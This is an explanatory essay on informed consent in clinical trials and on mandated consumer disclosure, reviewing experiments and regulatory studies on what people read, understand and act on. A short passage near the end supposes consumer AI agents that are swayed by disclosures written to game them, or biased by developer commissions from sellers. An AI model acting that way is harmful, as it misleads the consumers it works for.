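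If the theory is right, explaining what research is for before describing a particular study should help. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues tested this "scientific reframing" in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) on 154 patients with cancer, depression, diabetes, hypertension or heart disease. Each patient watched a narrated consent presentation for an imaginary trial in their own condition, but 74 of them, chosen at random, first watched a twelve-minute slideshow. It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that patients are assigned to treatments by chance, which the researcher cannot influence. It also explained why trials limit doses and keep doctors from knowing which treatment each patient receives. It said outright that researchers do all this to make the results valid, not to improve participants' care.

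The reframing group then averaged 24.9 on the ten-item scale, against 30.9 for the 80 patients who saw only the ordinary presentation. (The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the reframing group, but the results give 24.9, which fits the reported six-point difference.) The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 to 10 points. Christopher and colleagues equate six points with getting two or three more of the ten items right, so the slideshow reduced the misconception but left much of it in place. Patients at every level of education appeared to benefit.

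Researchers had long worried that participants who understood this would refuse to enrol. In the reframing group, 38 of 74 said they would join, compared with 45 of 80 in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance because the choice was hypothetical and, by a rough calculation from those counts, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 11. It is more telling that willing and unwilling patients had almost identical misconception scores, 27.9 and 27.8, which gives no sign that the misconception made people say yes.

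The experiment also leaves some doubt about the theory of frames. The slideshow covered much the same points as the scale, which patients filled in soon after watching. The comparison group did not get twelve extra minutes of ordinary facts, so part of the gain may have come from extra teaching rather than a new frame.

The theory is still persuasive about what kind of information is missing. The therapeutic misconception is a mistake about whose interests the person asking for consent is serving, and a list of risks doesn't correct it. Suppose the investigator tells Mark about every known side-effect and the 5 per cent odds. He may believe all of it and still assume that she will change his dose if it isn't working, which the trial's design doesn't allow. Until he knows this, he will take the list as a warning from someone who is looking after him.

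The mistake does more harm the further the trial departs from the care the person expects. Horng and Grady would sometimes tolerate it in a late-stage trial that closely resembles ordinary treatment, if efforts to correct it have failed. Wendler (2012), in *Time to stop worrying about the therapeutic misconception*, goes further and argues that researchers should stop trying to measure or dispel it and instead ask what people need to understand about each study. That is sensible for a trial comparing two established drugs with similar effects, where a patient may lose little by leaving the choice to chance. But even a small departure can matter to someone who joined for a particular reason. MRCT Center's *Therapeutic Misconception Revisited* (2025), the record of a meeting of research-ethics specialists, mentions a patient who entered a study hoping for a higher dose of a medication and felt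 deceived on learning that chance would determine the dose.

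## Why do disclosure rules so often fail to inform consumers?

Unlike trial participants, who usually have someone to explain the study and answer questions, a borrower or online shopper usually gets a document that the firm's lawyers drafted to satisfy a rule, and decides alone whether to read it. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider attacked mandated disclosure in a 2011 article and a 2014 book. They searched the statutes of three states and found several hundred that require disclosure, by businesses as varied as payday lenders, dog breeders and schools for traffic offenders. They argue that such rules keep failing because they require too much of everyone involved, and that better drafting will rarely fix them.

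A disclosure rule succeeds only if a long series of steps goes well. Lawmakers must identify a real problem, choose the facts that would help, and describe them clearly. Firms must work out what the rule requires, gather the information, and present it fairly. Consumers must notice the information, read it, understand it, remember it, and use it to choose better.

Consumers must get through five steps for a disclosure to inform them, and the losses at each step multiply. If four in five of the consumers who reach each step get through it, only about a third (0.8⁵) complete all five. If three in five do, only 8 per cent complete them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that failure is not inevitable, and *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, objects that they ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work.

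### Before anyone reads a word

Lawmakers often write disclosure rules in response to a particular misfortune. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe Rena Truman, a Californian who died of cervical cancer. Her doctor had repeatedly urged her to have a Pap smear, which tests for the disease, without explaining what might happen if she didn't. After a death like hers, anyone can name the missing fact, but lawmakers have to choose the facts in advance, for everybody, so they tend to play safe and require a lot of them. Doctors and firms who face a vague rule tend to play safe too, and disclose a lot. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list more than twenty side-effects of aspirin, including hepatitis, intestinal bleeding and life-threatening allergic reactions, and ask which of them a doctor should mention.

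Disclosures can mislead even when regulators define their terms precisely. European Union guidelines told drug makers to call a side-effect "common" if it occurs in 1 to 10 per cent of users, but patients who read the word estimated the risk at about 45 per cent on average, and doctors estimated it at about 25 per cent.

Organizations that want to comply with disclosure rules may not manage it. The Clery Act requires some 6,600 American colleges to publish their crime figures. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so if five students are attacked in one incident, it counts as five assaults, but if they are robbed, it counts as one robbery. A specialist who audits colleges told a reporter that she had never found one in full compliance. The published figures are also totals, not rates, so a large college looks more dangerous than an equally safe small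 one. A college that encourages students to report crimes looks more dangerous too.

Other firms would rather consumers didn't notice the information. ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, gives examples from both countries. Australian payday lenders must warn website visitors that small loans are expensive. A consumer group found that some lenders put the warning at the bottom of the page, below where people apply, or partly covered it with another message. Others showed it only after the customer had entered contact details. Car dealers sold low-value insurance at the end of a long day of choosing and financing a car, sometimes after staff had spent up to 40 minutes filling in application forms that the customer had not asked for.

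A product's name can also influence consumers more than the document that describes it does. Dutch banks sell interest-only mortgages under a name that roughly means "repayment-free". About three in ten holders are not fully aware that they will still owe the whole debt at the end of the term.

### Too long, and too many

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two problems of quantity, one of which is overload, when a single document contains more than a person can absorb. In *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, Whalen gives the example of the 15,000 words of terms that come before a 99-cent iTunes download, which would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

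Accumulation occurs when people receive more disclosures than they have time to read, however good each one is. Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate this with an imaginary man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets in an ordinary day. He starts with the warnings on his pills and the sticker on the toaster cord, then reads a towing company's form, the terms of two news sites, an insurance policy, a two-page sheet about his flu jab and a 2,023-word privacy notice from the pharmacy. In the evening he falls asleep while reading the papers for refinancing his house.

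Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor (2008) of Carnegie Mellon University estimated how long it would take to read website privacy policies, using those of the 75 most popular websites and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, a policy averaged about 2,500 words, and they estimated that an average American visited 1,462 websites a year. On these figures, each policy would take about 10 minutes to read, and reading one for every website visited would take about 244 hours a year.

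- One policy: 2,500 words ÷ 250 words a minute = 10 minutes.
- One year: 1,462 policies × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours.
- One day: 14,620 minutes ÷ 365 = about 40 minutes.

That is about thirty eight-hour working days. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average hourly wage and an hour at work at twice that wage. They estimated a national cost of around $781 billion a year, not counting time spent comparing different sites' policies.

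The estimate is rough because it assumes that every site's policy is as long as those of popular sites and that people read each policy once a year. But even if the true figure were only a quarter as large, a conscientious user would still spend ten minutes a day reading privacy policies. Cranor, who studies these policies professionally, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

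Shortening documents helps much more with overload, where a single disclosure is too long, than with accumulation, where there are too many disclosures. If every website cut its policy in half, reading them all would still take 20 minutes a day. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler mortgage form that did well in careful testing. But that form is one of at least 50 that borrowers receive when they complete a mortgage, often more than a hundred pages in all, as Ben-Shahar (2014) notes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, he and Schneider compare people's attention to an overgrazed common pasture. Each lawmaker uses a little of it for a good purpose, and no agency has the authority to reduce the total number of disclosures.

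### How many people read?

Almost nobody reads online contract terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of software licences by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, which found that roughly one shopper in a thousand looked at the terms before agreeing. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, long enough to read about 120 words at 250 words a minute. The average licence had more than 2,000 words. In a less formal test, the software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering $1,000 to a user who responded to it. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

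Reading rates are much higher in surveys, where people report their own behaviour. In the surveys that ASIC and AFM collected, between 16 and 29 per cent said that they had read or used the disclosure for an insurance policy, a bank product or a website. Part of the gap is probably real, because a home insurance policy matters more to most buyers than a software licence, but people probably also overstate their reading because they don't like to admit that they signed something unread. A Dutch survey of documents describing financial advisers' services found that nearly half of consumers had not read theirs, and only about one in ten had read it thoroughly.

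One reader in a thousand seems too few to make a firm improve its terms for everybody. Some economists think low readership need not matter, because a few careful readers may have this effect if the firm can't tell who they are, but firms can sometimes give careful readers a better deal separately. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a contract from the cable company Comcast that required customers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court, unless they opted out within 30 days by notifying the company. Customers who didn't read the small print lost their right to sue without noticing.

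### What do readers understand?

The annual percentage rate, which is central to the Truth in Lending Act, is one of the most carefully designed disclosures in American law. It applies to the balance borrowers still owe, which shrinks as they repay. Consumers became more aware of the rate after the Act, but most apparently misread it as a percentage of the sum they first borrowed. A one-year loan of $1,000, repaid in instalments with $60 of interest, has a true annual rate of nearly 11 per cent, so a borrower who makes this mistake will expect to pay nearly $110 in interest. She can still use the rate to tell which of two similar loans is cheaper, which was the Act's main purpose, but she will misjudge what borrowing costs her compared with paying from her savings.

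Mortgage forms cause more basic confusion. In tests that the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2007, many borrowers thought the "amount financed" on the federal form was the size of their loan, but it is the loan minus the finance charges they pay in advance. Someone who borrows $200,000 and pays $5,000 of these charges would see $195,000 on the form and might think she owed only that. Borrowers also mistook a "discount fee" they had to pay for a discount they would receive. The Commission's staff thought simpler forms could improve understanding, which counts against the claim in Ben-Shahar's 2014 summary that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

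Some of these mistakes come from missing background knowledge, and clearer wording does little to prevent them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe people choosing a health plan who took one plan's high rate of hospital admissions for pneumonia as a sign that it was generous about hospital care. The high rate more likely meant that the plan had failed to vaccinate its members. The figure was accurate, but it pushed them towards the worse plan.

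Consumers can also misunderstand official approvals and mandatory warnings. When the Dutch financial regulator AFM approves a prospectus, the document that a company publishes to sell an investment, it checks that the text is complete, consistent and clear, but not that it is true. In 2012 a third of Dutch investors thought that approval meant the contents were correct, and 43 per cent thought so in 2016. Australian advisers who give general advice must warn clients that the advice is not based on their circumstances. Only 41 per cent of people in research by the regulator ASIC understood the limits of such advice, and 38 per cent thought that the adviser had to consider their finances.

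### Do people use what they know?

People may also remember a disclosure perfectly and ignore it. Dutch advertisements for credit must carry the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". Within six months of its introduction, more than 80 per cent of the population could recite it, and in 2009 the regulator, AFM, declared it a success. But recall did not show whether people borrowed more carefully. When AFM later tested what people did after seeing the warning, it found no measurable effect on how often they clicked on advertisements, how they browsed, or what they chose when they asked for a quote. The experiments covered only short-term effects, so a slow change in attitudes remains possible.

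Laboratory experiments isolate this step by giving people little to do except read and choose. Researchers at Monash University asked 406 Australians to choose among home contents insurance policies, one of which was objectively the best. Some received the insurer's full disclosure statement and others a two-page key facts sheet.

| Choice | Key facts sheet | Full statement |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 41% | 41% |
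| Middling policy | 35% | 20% |
| Bad policy | 11% | 10% |
| No insurance | 13% | 29% |

Fewer people who got the short sheet went without insurance, but they bought the middling policy instead, and the share who chose the best one stayed the same. In some groups, as many as 42 per cent chose the worst policy. Real buyers have less time and more distractions than people in a laboratory. In a separate ASIC study, 20 per cent of people who had bought home insurance or thought of switching it said they had read the full statement. If those readers chose as well as the people in the laboratory, about 8 per cent of buyers would both read the statement and pick the best policy.

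The results support ASIC and AFM's claim that simplifying a document does not simplify the decision. A credit card is a way to pay, a loan and a source of cash, and it often comes with insurance and reward points. Even with a one-page summary, the buyer must weigh these features against each other. In Irish research that the regulators cite, people became very bad at telling good deals from bad ones when they had to consider more than two or three features. People with more education or better arithmetic did only slightly better. A summary that keeps all the features therefore gives buyers too much to weigh, and one that drops some may omit the feature that matters to a particular buyer.

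A better document can still help, as an experiment by the regulator AFM shows. AFM asked 384 Dutch investors to divide €10,000 among three bonds, one of which was at least as good as the others on cost, risk and return. Of those who got a three-page Key Information Document, 34 per cent put everything into the best bond, compared with 24 per cent of those who got a four-page summary of the prospectus. The gap was wider for putting at least half the money into the best bond, which 67 per cent of the first group did and 40 per cent of the second. People who got both documents did no better than those who got the Key Information Document alone. Even so, two-thirds of those who got only the Key Information Document put some money into a worse bond.

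People who do use a simplified disclosure may use it in ways its designers did not expect. Australian pension funds must publish a one-page "dashboard" about each product, so that savers can match its risks and returns to their own needs. When Hazel Bateman and colleagues tested the dashboard in experiments, about three-quarters of participants ignored the risk information, and only 5 per cent used all or nearly all of the items. The pie chart of the fund's investments influenced people most. Many seemed to favour charts with even slices, following a rule of thumb that money should be spread evenly, although every fund on offer was already well diversified.

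According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, most borrowers ask only whether they can afford the monthly payment. That question is sensible and easy to answer, but it makes the annual percentage rate nearly irrelevant to their decision, because a lender can lower the payment on an expensive loan by spreading it over more years.

Expert advice does not solve the problem, because clients find advice hard to judge too. Australian advisers must give each client a statement explaining the basis of their advice and what they earn from it. ASIC followed 64 people aged 50 to 69 who had sought advice about retirement and had its analysts assess the advice they received. Eighty-six per cent of the clients thought their advice was good, but the analysts rated 3 per cent of it good, 58 per cent adequate and 39 per cent poor. The study was small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Disclosing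 an adviser's conflicts of interest can even make some clients trust the adviser more.

In some cases, a warning about cost cannot help because consumers already know the cost and borrow out of need. Researchers working for ASIC interviewed 20 people who had taken out payday loans. Most knew that the loans were expensive and that one could lead to another. They borrowed because they had a bill to pay or children to feed and saw few other choices. One said that without such loans they would be on the streets.

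ASIC and AFM acknowledge that their case studies concern particular products and do not generalise. They also consider disclosure necessary, because journalists, competitors and regulators use it and because a customer may need the document later in a dispute. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are more critical and say that little would be lost by abandoning mandates that don't work. The evidence supports the regulators' position better, because most of it shows that individual buyers do not read or use disclosures and does not address how others use them.

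### Why do the rules persist?

Disclosure rules are easy to pass. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to none. Such laws cost the government little, and they appeal both to people who trust markets and to people who want consumers to decide for themselves. Firms seldom fight them hard, because the alternative may be a rule limiting what they can sell.

The costs of a disclosure rule come later and fall on the institutions that must comply with it. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a programme to comply with one federal law, which requires hospitals to tell patients about living wills and similar instructions for their future care. Thousands of other institutions also had to comply. Lawmakers rarely investigated beforehand whether patients wanted the information or could use it.

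Failures seldom discredit mandated disclosure, because anyone can blame the particular form instead. American mortgage lenders already had to make many disclosures before the 2008 housing crash, and Congress responded to the crash in part by requiring them to give borrowers a new, more inclusive version of the annual percentage rate three days before the deal. Each scandal creates a reason to add a disclosure, but nobody has a comparable reason to remove one, because people harmed by a missing warning can testify before a committee, while those who overlooked an important warning among too many others can't be identified.

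Disclosure also protects the firms that provide it. American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that is both unfairly obtained and unfairly one-sided, under a doctrine called unconscionability. Customers often try to prove that a term was unfairly obtained by showing that the firm hid it, but this is much harder if the firm has a signed form that met the legal requirements. In *Riensche v. Cingular Wireless* (2006), a federal court in Washington State rejected such a claim about an arbitration clause in a mobile-phone contract. The court held that the customer, who had unlimited time to review the clause, had a reasonable opportunity to understand it.

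## When does disclosure help, and when does it backfire?

Several scholars accept most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence but reject their conclusion that lawmakers should give up on mandated disclosure. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, puts his agreement with them at roughly 85 per cent. He mainly objects that they never define success. Each step between a disclosure rule and a better decision can work for some people and not for others, so every disclosure fails if success means that every consumer understands and uses the information. How many people need to complete every step for a disclosure to count as a success depends on how burdensome the disclosure is and what it prevents.

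A disclosure can correct one mistake while confusing people about something else. Craswell describes an experiment by Cornelia Pechmann on an advertisement for the delivery company UPS, which truthfully claimed to charge $3 less than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of the people who saw it, 37 per cent also wrongly concluded that UPS was cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. Adding a line of small print that limited the comparison to 10:30 delivery cut that share to 29 per cent. But the share who correctly understood that UPS was cheaper for 10:30 delivery also fell, from 47 to 33 per cent. Craswell would weight the number of people helped or confused by how much each mistake harms them. Correcting eight people in a hundred about a fatal side-effect would justify a good deal of confusion about minor matters, but correcting as many about a parcel rate probably would not.

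Craswell found no study cited in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2011 article that weighed the costs of disclosure against its benefits and came out against disclosure. That undermines their claim that the costs generally far outweigh the benefits, but it doesn't show that most disclosures are worth having. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) expects that a case-by-case assessment would lead lawmakers to repeal many existing rules. He objects only to their presumption against mandated disclosure as a whole.

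### Disclosures that change sellers

A disclosure can help buyers choose among the products on sale, which Craswell calls a static effect. It can also push sellers to improve their products, which he calls a dynamic effect. Let *s* be a product's true quality on some point, such as safety, and *r* the quality that buyers believe it has. A disclosure helps buyers choose by moving *r* closer to *s*. It pushes sellers to improve by making *r* change by about the same amount as *s* when a seller changes *s* (∂*r*/∂*s* is close to 1).

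Suppose every ladder on the market lasts five years and buyers know it. Their beliefs are accurate, so *r* = *s*. But if a firm built a ten-year ladder and buyers still assumed it would last five, the firm could not charge more for it, so probably nobody would build one.

Tests of what individual buyers understand therefore can't show whether a disclosure has improved the market. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study in which only 22 per cent of 200 patients could work out from the label how much net carbohydrate two slices of low-carb bread contained. Yet the economist Alan Mathios found that nutrition labels changed the market for salad dressing. Before labels became compulsory in 1994, generally only low-fat dressings carried them. High-fat dressings were already slowly losing market share, and they lost it much faster once labels were compulsory. Craswell counts this as a dynamic effect,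 though buyers may have chosen differently among dressings already on the shelf.

His cigarette example is better evidence that sellers respond. Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, American smokers could compare brands' tar and nicotine levels in magazines or advertisements only in some years. Average levels typically fell when the figures were available and stopped falling when they weren't. Public attitudes to smoking did not reverse every three or four years, so the figures themselves probably had some effect. They may also have done harm, if smokers took "low tar" to mean safe.

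When a disclosed fact differs between brands, the better brands have a reason to spend their own money publicising it. Some cigarette companies advertised their tar levels, but none ever advertised the Surgeon General's warning, which was identical on every packet.

Disclosure may improve sellers' behaviour even when buyers hardly react. One of the 2015 essays in The Regulatory Review reports that after Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the badly rated ones, although patient numbers did not change. When water companies had to tell customers about contaminants, large ones cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent, even though few customers can switch suppliers. The essay suggests that managers fear looking bad in public and can no longer claim ignorance of a problem they have had to measure. Some of the dialysis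 improvement may be chance, since centres that do unusually badly in one period tend to do better in the next.

### Restaurant grades and payday loans

The best-known success is the hygiene card in Los Angeles restaurant windows. The county had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card. The card showed an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything lower. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, and others at first let owners choose.

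Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) combined inspection records with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B restaurants, and fell by about 1 per cent at C restaurants. After allowing for changes in the scoring rules, inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points under compulsory display and 3.25 points under voluntary display.

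Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors. To tell these apart, Jin and Leslie turned to hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, which dirty restaurants should not affect. The logic is a triple difference:

effect = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere)

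ΔF is the change in the logarithm of hospital admissions for food-borne illness after the cards arrived, and ΔD is the same change for other digestive disorders. The cards cut admissions for food-borne illness by an estimated 20 per cent.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited that figure in 61 per cent of the adoption debates the researchers identified. The paper also found that the figure was probably wrong. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which investigators traced mainly to a single egg ranch, had struck the south of the state a few years before the cards, and illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella fell from 20.0 to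 16.1 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, but from 20.3 to 12.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced cards in 1998, they found an effect just as large.

The original model also relied on the assumption that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

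In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to central and northern California. They accept that it is not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles cards may also have influenced restaurants in nearby counties. That would not explain why salmonella in Orange County had begun to fall by 1996. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The cards therefore probably still changed where people ate, but there is little evidence that they prevented illness, and without the hospital data it is hard to rule out that scores rose because inspectors graded more leniently.

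In other cities, restaurant grades have given diners little information. *Fudging the nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a New York restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score at later inspections.

Disclosure also helped payday borrowers. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) worked with a national chain of American payday lenders. Payday lenders make small loans that are due on the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers repeatedly pay a fee to renew them. Staff handed borrowers their cash in an envelope, and the researchers randomly varied the information on it. One version showed in dollars how the fees on a $300 loan add up, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 for the same debt on a credit card.

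Borrowers who were shown the total of six fees in dollars took out payday loans about 11 per cent less often over the next four months. Comparing the annual percentage rate with rates on other kinds of credit had a weaker effect. Most people who saw the dollar total kept borrowing, as one would expect if they had bills to pay and few alternatives. The total may still have helped some borrowers who knew the loan was expensive but hadn't added up the fees.

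The hygiene card and the envelope both gave people one fact that they already cared about and could compare across options. Both also arrived close to a decision. A diner sees the card at the door, and a borrower who has just received the cash will have to decide within weeks whether to renew. Timing and prominence matter even when the fact is already public. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review website Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut intentions to buy from them by a further 9 per cent.

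Few of the decisions that trouble lawmakers, such as choosing an insurance policy, can be reduced to a single fact.

### Influence without understanding

Some disclosures change what people do without teaching them much. Bubb cites a study of Starbucks in which posting calorie counts cut the calories in an average purchase by 6 per cent. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. The signs apparently drew their attention to the subject.

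Graphic cigarette warnings probably work in a similar way. Researchers asked American smokers how many smokers in a hundred would die of a smoking-related illness. The correct answer is about 50, and Bubb calculates that only 41.5 per cent of those surveyed guessed too low. A picture of diseased lungs that raises everybody's estimate would therefore make most smokers' beliefs less accurate. Yet one study estimated that such pictures cut smoking in Canada by 12 to 20 per cent. Bubb doesn't object to the pictures, but he thinks regulators should defend them openly as attempts to change behaviour and weigh their costs and benefits as they would need to for a ban.

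He adds that if regulators know what is best for nearly everyone, a direct rule often works better than a label. Hardly anyone wants to pay higher fees for the same investment returns, so he suggests barring high-cost, actively managed funds from workplace pension plans.

Another essay in The Regulatory Review goes further and calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". One of its examples is the "yo-yo" car sale. A dealer takes the customer's old car, gives her a new one and congratulates her, although no lender has yet agreed to finance the purchase. She stops looking for a loan, and the dealer can then call her back and press her into a more expensive loan. A form stating that the finance is conditional would give her little protection, because the dealer has arranged the sale so that she relies on having the car. The essay recommends banning the practice by law.

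The US Federal Trade Commission reached a similar conclusion about debt collection in the 1980s. It considered making lenders disclose how harshly their contracts treated people who fell behind, perhaps as a score. But a lender that advertised leniency would attract the borrowers most likely to default, so lenders had no reason to compete for a good score. The Commission banned the worst practices instead.

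Direct rules also have drawbacks. According to the Regulatory Review essay that described the dialysis ratings, minimum standards can keep new firms out and remove cheap, low-quality options that some people want. They may also rest on the same imperfect data as a published rating, whose flaws outsiders can at least see. The case for a rule is strongest when almost nobody would knowingly choose what it forbids, as with the yo-yo sale.

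### Telling people about a conflict of interest

An adviser who earns a commission on a product has a reason to recommend it, and the standard remedy is to make the adviser disclose the commission. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Other participants acted as advisers, who could study the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested figure. The estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, but the advisers' pay varied.

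In one group, advisers, like the estimators, earned more when the estimates were accurate, and their suggestions averaged about $16.50. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the higher the estimators guessed. Their suggestions averaged about $20 when the estimators did not know about this incentive and about $24 when the estimators were told.

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than those who didn't. But disclosure had led advisers to add about $4 to their advice, which was more than the extra discount, so the final guesses were higher than when the conflict was secret. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more.

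Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners, and may also feel free to do so once they have given fair warning. The estimators had a harder problem, because you can know that advice is biased without knowing by how much, and it is difficult to ignore a number once you have heard it. Their advisers were strangers with no reputation or professional duty at stake, so the effect may be smaller where an adviser could lose clients or face a lawsuit.

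Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, had people choose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser who would gain if they picked the worse one. People who learned of the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Refusing had become awkward because it could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, and some people felt they ought to help the adviser. A patient whose surgeon admits to earning more from an operation could feel the same discomfort.

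The pressure weakened when the information came from someone other than the adviser, or when the adviser did not know the recipient had it. It also weakened when people could decide in private or change their minds later. These conditions are easy to arrange. A clinic could send patients a statement of its doctors' financial interests before the appointment and let them give their decision from home.

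Disclosure also improves advisers' behaviour if they are free to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein report experiments in which advisers could accept or reject an incentive that conflicted with the other person's interest. Having to disclose the incentive led more of them to reject it, so that they could truthfully say they had no conflict. This is a dynamic effect in Craswell's sense. It cannot occur when the conflict comes with the job, as it does for a surgeon whom the hospital pays per operation, so in those cases the law has to rely on other duties.

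### Readers who act for the consumer

A document that almost no consumers read can still protect them if someone competent reads it. Professional investors study company accounts, and their trading moves the share price that everyone else pays. *Disclosure as Distribution* notes that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that disclosure can benefit naive people in markets where some readers are sophisticated. Journalists at *Reader's Digest* and *Consumer Reports* did similar work, publishing cigarette tar levels years before the US government began its own tests. Ho wants cities to release their detailed inspection records so that outsiders can check whether a restaurant's grade means anything and explain it to diners.

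Such readers can be mistaken or compromised. The Regulatory Review essay on yo-yo sales points out that some businesses pay for favourable Yelp reviews. Credit rating agencies examine a borrower's finances and grade its bonds for investors, but the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 crash, the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later failed.

Busch, a professor of European private law, proposes in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026) that each consumer's own AI agent should read disclosures for them. Such agents can already search the web and carry out tasks for their users. Busch argues that information overload matters much less when software reads the documents, since it can process far more text than a person can. The agent could then pick out the few points that matter to its user, such as spare parts for a shopper who cares about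 repairs or materials for one with an allergy.

Lawmakers could respond by relaxing disclosure duties, on the theory that a capable agent will find what it needs in reviews and expert reports. Busch would rather make firms publish more detail than any person would want, in a structured form that software can read. The European Union has begun to move this way. Its Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format, and between 2026 and 2030 many kinds of product will need a digital "passport" that records their materials, manufacture and options for repair.

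Relaxing the duties would leave consumers dependent on the quality of their agents, and Busch warns that many could not judge it. The Australian study of retirement advice showed that people already struggle to judge the quality of human advisers.

A stand-in reader therefore needs more than the ability to read long documents. It must have information about what the consumer wants, including things the consumer hasn't thought to mention. It must also be able to check the seller's figures, because a firm that knows software will read its disclosures can write them to get a favorable assessment from it. Finally, it must summarize its findings in a form the consumer can act on, and that summary can mislead by omission.

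Above all, the agent has to work for the consumer. If its developer takes a commission from sellers, it has the same conflict of interest as the advisers in the coin-jar study, and disclosing the commission would not show users how much to discount its advice.

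## Can better explanation raise lay understanding?

Doctors and researchers can try to explain the choice better to the person who has to make it, instead of finding someone else to read the document. They have tried decision aids, plainer forms, videos, longer conversations and quizzes, and tested many of these in randomised trials.

### Decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out what matters most to them. According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, it is meant to supplement the conversation with a clinician.

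Suppose a woman with a badly worn knee is considering a joint replacement, and her clinic sends her a decision aid a week before the appointment. It states the decision and lists the options, including carrying on as she is. For each option, it gives the number of people in a hundred who end up with less pain and the number who have complications. She then rates how much she cares about walking without pain, avoiding an operation, and getting back to work quickly. She takes her ratings to the surgeon, who can see that she dreads the recovery more than she minds the pain. An ordinary information leaflet would not include the rating exercise, so the surgeon might never have learned this from a patient who received only a leaflet.

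*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, most often about heart disease and cancer. The last column of the table gives the reviewers' confidence in each result.

| Outcome | Aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Certainty |
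|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Choice matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Clinician makes the decision | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No reliable difference | −3.05 to 0.59 points | 22 | High |

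The absolute gain these ratios imply depends on how many patients would understand the risks without an aid. If 30 in 100 would have an accurate idea of the risks under usual care, an aid would raise that to about 58.

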